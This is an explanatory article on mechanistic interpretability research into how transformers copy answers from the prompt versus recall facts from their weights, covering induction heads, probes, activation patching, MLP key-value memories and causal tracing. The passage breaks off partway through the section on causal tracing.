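# Copying from the prompt versus recalling from the weights: internal signals in transformers and their use for checking where an answer came from

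## What does it mean for an answer to come from the prompt or from the weights?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. The prompt and the weights determine the continuation. The prompt is the text the model receives, and the weights are billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards. Either one can supply a fact. If a user pastes in a document and asks about it, the model can take the answer from the document, and researchers call information used this way contextual knowledge. Without a document, the model can often still answer from parametric knowledge, meaning facts it can recover from the weights because it was trained on large amounts of text.

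Many products rely on both the prompt and the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt for the model to base its answer on. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, point out that errors in such systems often arise because the model ignores a good passage. They cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled, and argue that the airline could have checked the answer against its official policy if it had known where the answer came from.

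### Support, availability and use

A small experiment illustrates the difficulty. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) questions such as "What is the capital of France?", each preceded by a one-sentence document. They told the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted their own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. The first two columns below show the documents and the typical answers. The other three follow from those, assuming the model can name the capital of France unaided.

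| Document in the prompt | Answer | Does the document support the answer? | Where was the answer available? | Which source did the computation use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Yes | Prompt and weights | Unclear from the words |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Yes | Prompt | Prompt |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | No | Weights | Weights |
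| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | No | Weights | Weights |

Support is a relation between the document and the answer, so anyone who has both texts can check it without examining the model. Availability concerns which sources the model could have drawn on, and use concerns which it did draw on. With the Tokyo document or the sentence about snow, only one source could have supplied the answer, so the model must have used that source. With the true document, both the prompt and the weights could have supplied "Paris" (the answer is overdetermined), so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

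The source of an answer matters even when the answer is right and the document supports it. Suppose the document is a company's price list, and the model produces the correct price from its weights without using the list. Its answers will match the list until the company changes a price. Whether an answer is true is a separate question from where it came from or whether the document supports it, since "Tokyo" is fully supported by its document but false.

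Every answer depends on both the prompt and the weights. When the model recalls a fact from its weights, it is responding to a question in the prompt, and when it copies from a document in the prompt, it uses its weights to do so. It therefore makes more sense to ask which source supplied the specific content, such as "Paris" rather than some other city.

### How a transformer produces the next token

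The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. These vectors start the residual stream, a running vector at every token position to which each layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another. Each residual stream vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

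Each layer has two parts, and both add to the stream. Writing *x*ᵢ for the vector at position *i*, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, one layer computes:

*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ + (sum of the attention heads' outputs at position *i*)

*x*ᵢ″ = *x*ᵢ′ + MLP(*x*ᵢ′)

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. For position *i*, it computes an attention weight *a*ᵢⱼ for every position *j* up to and including *i*, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ *W*, where *W* is a matrix fixed for that head by training. Elhage and colleagues stress that where the head takes information from (the *a*'s) is separable from what it carries over (the *W*). For example, at the last position of the prompt, a head might put most of its attention weight on "Tokyo" in the document and write a vector that raises the score of "Tokyo" as the next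 token. Induction heads do a version of this when they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular interpretation of this as a memory lookup, in which columns of the first matrix act as pattern detectors and each detector that fires adds its row of the second matrix to the stream. This interpretation helps explain why people look for stored facts in MLP layers.

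After the final layer the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. The results are the logits, one score per token, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum and this last step is linear, the score of a token splits up as well:

logit("Paris") = (sum over heads of output · *u*) + (sum over MLP layers of output · *u*) + (initial vector · *u*)

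Here *u* is the column for "Paris". The split lets researchers measure each component's direct contribution. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers use a difference between logits, such as logit("Tokyo") − logit("Paris"). A head that contributes positively to this difference pushes towards the document's false answer. The split doesn't capture indirect effects, so a head in an early layer that affects the answer only by changing what later layers compute may appear to contribute almost nothing.

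Copying from the prompt and recalling from the weights both depend on attention heads, so the two can't be separated by assigning copying to attention heads and recall to MLP layers. Only attention heads move information between positions, so information from the document must pass through them to reach the last position. In recall, the token "France" also comes before the position where the answer begins, so it too can affect the answer only through attention. High activity in an attention head therefore doesn't prove that the model copied the answer.

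### Tools that read activations

To find out which source a model used, researchers look at its activations, the vectors it computes as it turns tokens into logits. This requires full access to the model, so most of this work involves open-weight models (ones anyone can download), usually with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The logit lens is the tool that takes the least compute. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model had skipped the remaining layers. On the Tokyo prompt, the top token might be "Paris" halfway through the layers and "Tokyo" near the end. *PatchLens* (2026) warns against reading such a sequence as the model switching from one answer to another. Later layers may displace a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The lens is even less reliable in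 early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) concludes that the top predictions there are hard to trust, probably because the final unembedding step cannot decode vectors from so early in the computation. A variant called the tuned lens adds a small trained correction at each layer to address this problem.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. In its simplest form it computes

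*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation vector, *w* and *b* are numbers that the researcher fits, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For the present purpose one would collect activations from many runs, label each run "prompt" or "weights", fit *w* and *b* on some of them and measure accuracy on the rest. Unlike the logit lens, a probe can pick up properties that don't correspond to any single word.

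That flexibility also lets a probe learn things its makers did not intend. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task with random labels for words. A probe that does just as well on random labels has merely memorised which word is which. The check does not show whether a probe detects use or only availability. Suppose someone trains a probe to separate runs with "The capital of France is Paris" from runs with the sentence about snow. The probe could be almost perfectly accurate because the activations will differ according to whether the document mentioned France at all. Its accuracy would show that it can detect when the answer was available in the prompt, but not whether the model used it.

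### Tools that intervene

The other group of tools changes an activation and measures what happens to the output.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, its average output over many prompts, its output on another prompt, or its output on a noisy version of the input. If ablating one head switches the model's answer from "Tokyo" back to "Paris", that head mattered for following the document. Ferrando and colleagues note two complications. Zeros and noise can push the model into states it never reaches in ordinary use, so the damage may come from later layers receiving unusual input rather than from the missing information. Later components also sometimes compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair, which makes a component look dispensable when it normally contributes to the answer.

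Activation patching is a more controlled version of the same idea. The experimenter runs two prompts that differ only in whether the document says "Paris" or "Tokyo", and saves the activations from both. They then rerun the "Paris" prompt but replace one activation, such as a single head's output at the last position, with the same activation from the "Tokyo" run. The model recomputes everything downstream, and the shift in logit("Tokyo") − logit("Paris") measures the effect of that one activation. Replacing an activation in the original run tests whether it was necessary for the answer. To test whether it is sufficient, the experimenter instead restores the original activation in a run that has been altered. If two heads both carry "Tokyo", removing either one may change very little, even though restoring either one brings the answer back.

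Patching can only find what differs between the prompts, so its results depend heavily on which prompts are chosen. Swapping "Paris" for "Tokyo" picks out whatever carries the identity of the city. Swapping the document for a sentence about snow also picks out whatever registers the presence of a relevant fact, without separating the two.

Steering adds a chosen vector *u* to the activations, so *x* becomes *x* + α*u*, where α sets the strength. A common choice for *u* is the average activation in one set of runs minus the average in another. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which subtracting enough of a "sentiment" direction produced text of the opposite sentiment. Such results need a control, since a hard enough push in any direction may disturb an answer. Afendulev and colleagues compare their fitted directions with random ones of equal length. In one of their tests, the fitted direction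 switched 85% of answers from one source to the other, compared with 24% for random directions. In their other tests of this kind, the figure for random directions was 4.1% or lower. Even with good controls, successful steering shows that the output is sensitive to a direction, but not that the model ordinarily moves along that direction to reach its answers.

### Why a readable signal may be an unused one

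Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it, and that a single head works with a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. So a vector can easily carry a fact that no later component uses, and a probe will still find it.

The clearest demonstration comes from a toy problem. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could recover three variables from the activations: the nesting depth, a distance, and which bracket was on top of the stack (the last one opened and not yet closed). Removing the directions that the probes had found for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the attention link to the top-of-stack bracket made performance collapse. The two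 interventions are not quite alike, and a bracket model is much simpler than a chatbot, but the result is strong evidence that the model did not need the depth and distance information that the probes could read.

Something similar happens in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down the direction of a probe for true and false statements using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove behaviour. Features chosen for both their match to the probe and how strongly they were active flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as features chosen for their match alone.

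Steering can also succeed where decoding fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), steering a Llama base model on a country-and-capital task worked with an accuracy of 0.880, while the logit lens and the tuned lens both scored 0.056 at finding the answer in the intermediate layers. The tuned lens was meant to rule out that the information was present in a form the logit lens cannot decode. It only partly does so, because its corrections were diagonal, so they could stretch and shift each coordinate but not undo a rotation. Still, a lens's failure to find information is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch within one family of image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for objects influenced the prediction although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final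 layer, probes decoded the count well from vectors that no longer influenced the prediction.

Researchers usually address this by combining the two groups of tools. For example, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* summarises work in which Elazar and colleagues located a direction with a probe, removed it, and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) similarly follows up logit lens readings with interventions on the same states.

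### Two ways of fixing the ground truth

Training or testing a probe for the source of an answer requires some runs where that source is already known. The two usual ways of getting such runs both work by ruling out either the prompt or the weights.

Conflict prompts give the model a counterfactual document, a passage with a false answer to a question the model would otherwise get right. The run counts as copying from the prompt if the model gives the false answer, such as "Tokyo", and as recall if it gives the correct one, such as "Paris". Researchers discard runs with any other answer. Brink and colleagues object that this method confuses where an answer came from with how the model resolved a contradiction, so a probe that seems to detect the answer's source may instead have learned to detect how the model resolved the contradiction.

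The alternative is to ask for the fact without the document. Afendulev and colleagues replace the document with neutral filler and accept a fact as known if the model's reply, of at most 12 tokens, contains the true value and not the false one. Brink and colleagues used a similar test to build a dataset, AttriWiki. They asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for names from Wikipedia passages, using three prompt formats, and counted a name as known if any of the formats elicited it. Roughly half the names passed. They deleted every mention of a known name from its passage, so the model had nothing to copy, and left unknown names in place, so that in principle it had nothing to recall. However, recall in language models varies a good deal with the wording of the question, so a name that all three formats fail to elicit may still be in the weights.

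## How does a transformer copy from its prompt?

The simplest kind of copying is repetition. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next token, even for a model that has learned nothing about the Dursleys. By studying the weights of transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues worked out how they make this guess. The mechanism they found, the induction circuit, is now the usual starting point for explaining how larger models copy, though it covers only part of what those models do.

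### The induction circuit

Two matrices describe an attention head. The query-key matrix *M* determines where the head attends. Position *i* gives each position *j* a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

*s*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ *M* *x*ⱼᵀ

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

The output-value matrix is the *W* introduced earlier. If *u*ₜ is the unembedding column for token *t*, the head directly adds this much to the logit of *t*:

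Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ (*x*ⱼ *W* · *u*ₜ)

The logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of its input tokens when the attention weights are held fixed, so researchers can study *W* separately from *M*.

In a one-layer model, the vectors *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ contain information only about the tokens at those two positions. The score from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley" can therefore depend on the words "Mrs" and "Dursley", but not on the fact that "Mrs" came just before "Dursley" the first time. Such models still copy a great deal. Elhage and colleagues examined one in which, by their measure, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying heads. But these heads can copy a token only to places where it would usually be plausible, and they make characteristic mistakes. For example, a head that promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also promote "bay" after "keep … in", because *M*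 and *W* act separately and so can't single out particular combinations of three words.

A second layer removes this restriction. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at "Dursley" then also records that the preceding token was "Mrs". In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token with the recorded preceding token at every earlier position. When the current token is "Mrs", the head finds a match at "Dursley" and attends there, and its output-value matrix raises the logit of "Dursley". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first position in the text and adds almost nothing.

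Real circuits are more complicated than this. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug behind one of their diagrams, and the corrected version shows that two induction heads in their two-layer model also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In this circuit, an early head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position number, and the induction head then attends to the next position after it.

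### A worked example

Suppose a model has three ordinary tokens, A, B and C, and its prompt is a start marker followed by A B C A. Each residual stream vector has six entries. The first three record the current token, and the last three start at zero. The start marker's vector is all zeros.

The previous-token head puts all its attention on the previous position and copies the first three entries of that position's vector into the last three entries of the current position's vector. The vector at B changes from (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), which means "B, preceded by A".

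Now take the induction head at the final A. Its query-key matrix compares "current token" at the final position with "preceding token" at every position, and multiplies a match by 4:

| Position | Token | Recorded preceding token | Score from position 5 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | A | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | B | A | 4 | 0.932 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
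| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

The weight on B is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4) = 54.6 / 58.6 = 0.932. Suppose the output-value matrix copies the current-token entries and multiplies them by 3. The head then adds 3 × 0.932 = 2.80 to the logit of B, 0.05 to that of C, and 0.10 to that of A, which occurs twice. Assume that the rest of the model, drawing on what it learned in training, favours C:

| Token | Logit from the rest of the model | Added by the induction head | Final logit | Probability |
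|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3% |
| B | 0.5 | 2.80 | 3.30 | 75% |
| C | 2.0 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 22% |

Without the induction head, the model would have given C a probability of 74% and B only 16%. The head shifts the difference between them by about 2.7 in B's favour. If the rest of the model had favoured C by more than that, C would have been more likely than B even with 93% of the head's attention on B. So a strong attention weight on a word in the prompt doesn't show whether the model's answer came from there.

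### Scoring heads for copying

To find induction heads in larger models, Olsson and colleagues define them by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. During the second occurrence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying). The sequence has to be random because in ordinary text a head could do well by picking words that are generally likely to come next.

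The usual prefix-matching score is an average attention weight. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) repeats a sequence of 50 random tokens and measures how much attention each token in the second copy gives to the token that came after its match in the first copy. The score is the average over 1,000 sequences and lies between 0 and 1. The invented head above would score 0.93 on its one repeated token.

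Copying can also be measured from the weights alone. Multiplying the embedding matrix, *W* and the unembedding matrix gives a large table *T*, whose entry in row *t* and column *t*′ is the amount by which attending to token *t* raises the logit of *t*′. A copying head should have large positive numbers on the diagonal, where each token raises its own logit. Elhage and colleagues summarise the table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of *T* is a weighted mix of tokens that *T* only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor, so a positive eigenvalue means that attending to the mix promotes that same mix. The sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values gives a score:

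copying score = Σ λ / Σ |λ|

For the invented head, every diagonal entry of *T* is 3 and every other entry is 0, so all its eigenvalues are 3 and the score is 1. A random matrix would score around 0. Elhage and colleagues warn that the score measures copying only on average, since a matrix with all positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

### Evidence from training and ablation

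Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads might account for most of in-context learning, which they define as a model's tendency to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They measured it by comparing the loss (the negative log probability of the correct token) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

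In every model with more than one layer, the improvement between the two positions rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. An improvement of 0.4 corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, never showed this change. As expected from the circuit, the multi-layer models got better at predicting repeated names such as "The Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

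Timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning, especially as most of the models saw the same training text in the same order. So Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let each position's key include information from the position before, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The researchers also removed heads one at a time and found that induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models. In small models with MLP layers, they consider the same experiment only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most of it.

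The paper reports no ablations on its full-scale models. For those models, the argument that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests on correlations and on extrapolation from small models, as the paper acknowledges. The argument that they account for some of it is stronger, because the circuit should help wherever text repeats.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes another check of the circuit, which replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches avoided about 65% of the increase, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook description, which matches on one preceding token, therefore leaves out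 about a third of what the induction head contributed, even in a two-layer model.

### What later work revised

The main dispute since then concerns few-shot learning, in which a prompt shows a few worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that ablating 1% of the induction heads substantially reduced few-shot performance, and that blocking only their characteristic attention pattern reduced it by about as much.

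Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task rather than a particular token. To compute a head's function-vector score, they average its output over many correct prompts for a task, insert that average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score overlapped very little with the top 2% by function-vector score. Yet a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of the heads in its model, so removing the strongest induction heads could also remove part of the function-vector mechanism.

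Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. On the older measure, the drop in loss between two positions, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models, although the gap narrowed with size. They also report that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

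This result corrects the broad claim about in-context learning, but it has less bearing on copying because the correct answer did not appear in the prompt in these few-shot tests, so no head could have copied it. The two results are consistent if induction heads repeat text and other heads infer the task.

The evidence on copying itself is also more mixed than the original account suggests. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with very high induction scores in all eight of the small open models it examined, from 0.869 to 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Removing the single best head hurt copying significantly in three of the models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models, possibly because other heads compensated. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth hurt copying as much or more. In the smallest Pythia model, for instance, it lowered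 the copying measure by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for removing the head.

A low score doesn't rule out copying either. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), some models trained with a penalty on prefix matching still learned to repeat random sequences. They read the necessary information from positions one step away from where an induction head would attend.

### Copying that is not repetition

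Few questions about a document repeat its wording exactly. If the document says "The capital of France is Tokyo" and the prompt ends with "Answer:", no earlier "Answer:" precedes "Tokyo", so matching on the last token won't find the word. The model has to select it some other way before copying it.

Kevin Wang and colleagues studied a case of this in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Consider the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", but an induction head that matched only on "to" would promote "the", the word that followed "to" earlier. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that name-mover heads copy a name to the output, and interactions with heads in earlier layers select which name. A name-mover head can have much the same output-value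 behaviour as an induction head while its attention depends on different information. He and colleagues also cite later work that found the same components used in other tasks. A follow-up note to Elhage and colleagues' paper points out that the original analysis covered only a narrow kind of text.

Copying can also go beyond the exact word. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), distinguish copying tokens from copying concepts. Olsson and colleagues had already found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the test for induction heads on random text but also did something more abstract:

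| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

On text that moves between English, French and German, the translation head attends to the earlier word in another language that corresponds to the next word needed. Its low copying score may mean that later layers have to turn its output into the right word, as Olsson and colleagues also suspect. On lists in which each line had a label for its type, such as a month followed by an animal, the pattern-matching head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct type, even when another line shared one of the words.

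The most detailed evidence on copying names comes from experiments that He and colleagues published in September 2026. They tested one 36-layer model, Qwen3-8B-Base, by putting 100 names into short prompts such as "Here is a fact: Orwell is my friend. Question: What is my friend's name?" They counted answers that repeated the exact name separately from those that gave another name for the same person.

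To find out which layers copy the name, they let the model access it only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. They first ran the prompt up to the start of the window and saved the vector at the name's position. Next they ran the layers in the window, where the last position could attend to that vector, and saved the resulting vector at the last position. Finally they inserted this second vector into a prompt with an unrelated word in place of the name and ran the remaining layers. If the model output the right name, layers within the window must have moved it to the last position.

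No window in the first half of the model produced a correct answer, but the wider windows in the second half almost always did. Attention contributed most around layer 20 and near the end of the model, and blocking attention to the name in these two regions also impaired normal copying the most. Attention contributed less around layer 24. The window experiment covered only single-token names in four of the five prompt formats, and He and colleagues had first removed the cases in which cutting the other words off from the name, a side effect of the method, already produced a wrong name or garbled text. So the late layers can extract a name on their own in the remaining cases, which is narrower than the claim in the title.

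When the last position could attend to the name but the other words in the prompt could not, almost half of the answers named the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell" and "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". In two of the prompt formats, the model often failed altogether. For example, when asked which of "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" was a person's name, it answered "Mouse". In those two formats the last position had stopped attending strongly to the name, and restoring its attention by hand fixed almost all the failures. Letting the other words attend to the name in just two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, also restored much of the exact copying.

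The other words mostly didn't contain the name. When the last position couldn't attend to the name, nearly all answers were wrong. Adding an accurate description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", substantially increased the number of correct answers, though most were still wrong. A false description or the vague "a human" barely helped.

The word "George" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model must have taken from the prompt which person was meant and from its weights another name for that person. Anyone sorting answers by source would therefore have to count the "George" answers as coming from both. Such answers are possible because He and colleagues used famous names throughout. The weights would hold no alternative for an invented name or a price in a company document, and the experiments don't show how well the model would copy those exactly.

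### Replacing attention

Another way to test the role of attention is to compare transformers with models that don't have it. Mamba is a family of state-space models, which compress the text so far into a running state of fixed size instead of attending to individual earlier tokens. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared five Mamba models with Pythia transformers of similar size. Both families learned from the same collection of text and use the same tokens.

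The test covered 111 facts, including capitals, currencies, chemical symbols and authors. The researchers asked about each fact once without any text, six times with a false version planted in a text of unrelated true statements, and twice with the true version planted. That makes 999 items per model, of which 666 contained a falsehood. The texts had 9 or 31 lines, with the falsehood at the start, middle or end. The researchers told the models in the prompt to answer using only the text, so a model that repeated the falsehood was following the instruction.

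In the table below, a model "kept its own answer" if it gave the true answer and not the planted one. The "kept its own answer" percentages cover the 333 false items with 31-line texts.

| Pythia / Mamba size | Pythia repeated the falsehood (of 666) | Mamba repeated the falsehood (of 666) | Pythia kept its own answer | Mamba kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 312 | 271 | 2.1% | 8.7% |
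| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 2.1% | 20.1% |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 2.1% | 21.0% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 3.3% | 67.6% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 4.2% | 21.6% |

Sadi and colleagues disregard the smallest pair of models because both often failed to retrieve planted facts even when the text was their only source. In the other four pairs, Pythia almost always followed the text, while Mamba kept its own answer much more often. Four attention models from other families followed the planted statement on at least 98.8% of the items with 31-line texts. On 200 hard questions without any text, the two 2.8B models each got just 3 right. Those scores are too low to show whether attention, which also takes part in recall, helped Pythia on these questions.

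On facts that both 2.8B models could answer unaided, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 264 of 279 items with 31-line texts and Mamba on 210, so prior knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

It is harder to tell whether Mamba gave the text less weight or retrieved less from it. Sadi and colleagues favour the first explanation, and the results by type of fact fit it. The Mamba models (leaving out the smallest) followed the text on 67% of items about capitals but only 35% of those about authors, perhaps because the models associate authors' names more strongly with their books. But the 2.8B Mamba model also followed the text less when it was longer (76.3% with 31 lines, 93.7% with 9), and within the longer texts it did worst when the planted line was in the middle. A fixed-size state that gradually loses detail would produce the same pattern. Facts the model didn't already know provide a check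 on its retrieval, but at this size there were only 8 of them out of 111. The model retrieved 7 of the 8 from the longer text, so it could often read a planted line, but this doesn't show that it read one equally well when a stored answer competed with it.

The results also don't follow a trend with size. Mamba's rate of keeping its own answer jumps to 67.6% at 1.4 billion parameters and falls back to 21.6% at 2.8 billion. The two families differ in more than attention, including some of their training settings, so the contrast can't be attributed to attention alone. All the models are base models, without the later training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions, and none has more than about 3 billion parameters. Sadi and colleagues looked only at outputs, so their results don't show which heads did the copying in Pythia or whether Mamba's state still contained the planted answer when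 the model gave its own.

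## How does a transformer recall a fact from its weights?

When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it produces a word that is not in its prompt. The usual explanation is that MLP layers retrieve stored information about the Space Needle while the model processes the name, and attention heads later select the fact that completes the sentence. Most of the evidence comes from two older models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

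### MLP layers as key-value memories

The memory-lookup view of MLP layers comes from rewriting their formula. Hidden unit *i* has a key *k*ᵢ (its column in the first matrix) and a value *v*ᵢ (its row in the second). Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes:

MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

Here *f* is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The better *x* matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this is almost identical to a key-value memory, an earlier type of network that stores pairs of vectors and retrieves one by matching the other. A layer typically has four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable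 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Suppose *x* has four entries, which record France, Japan, "capital" and "currency" in that order, and each value raises the logit of one word by 1. When the question is about the capital of France, *x* is (1, 0, 1, 0):

| Key | Word its value promotes | *x* · *k* | Activation with ReLU | Activation with squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 |
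| (1, 0, 0, 1) | euro | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | Tokyo | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | yen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these were the only four words and nothing else affected their logits, "Paris" would have a probability of 53% with ReLU and 89% with squaring. If the layer's input contains only the name, so that *x* is (1, 0, 0, 0), the units for "Paris" and "euro" are equally active, and the layer adds both values. A lookup on the name alone therefore returns everything stored about France, and the selection between the results has to happen elsewhere in the model.

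The squaring version simplifies a memory that Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) construct in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*. They prove that a layer with three units for every pair of subject and answer can complete any stored fact from two of its three parts (subject, relation and answer). An MLP layer could therefore recall facts this way, but training might produce something quite different.

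Geva, Schuster and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 units in a trained 16-layer model. For each unit, they found the 25 text beginnings that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as sharing the last word "substitutes", while units in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

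The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word that a value promoted most matched the word that followed the unit's top example for at most 3.5% of units, far above the chance rate of 0.0004%. In layers 1 to 10, the match rate was close to zero. Hundreds of units were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the word that the whole layer promoted most was not the top word of any single unit. So it is unlikely that each fact has its own unit. The study didn't test whether a model relies on these layers when it answers a factual question.

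### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested that in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the experimenter saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
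3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but the experimenter puts back one saved vector, such as the residual stream at the last token of "Needle" after layer 15. The model computes everything downstream of it as usual.

If *P* is the probability of "Seattle" in a run, two differences summarise the result:

total effect = *P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)

indirect effect of the vector = *P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)

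*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector's original value raised the probability to 0.401, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.4.

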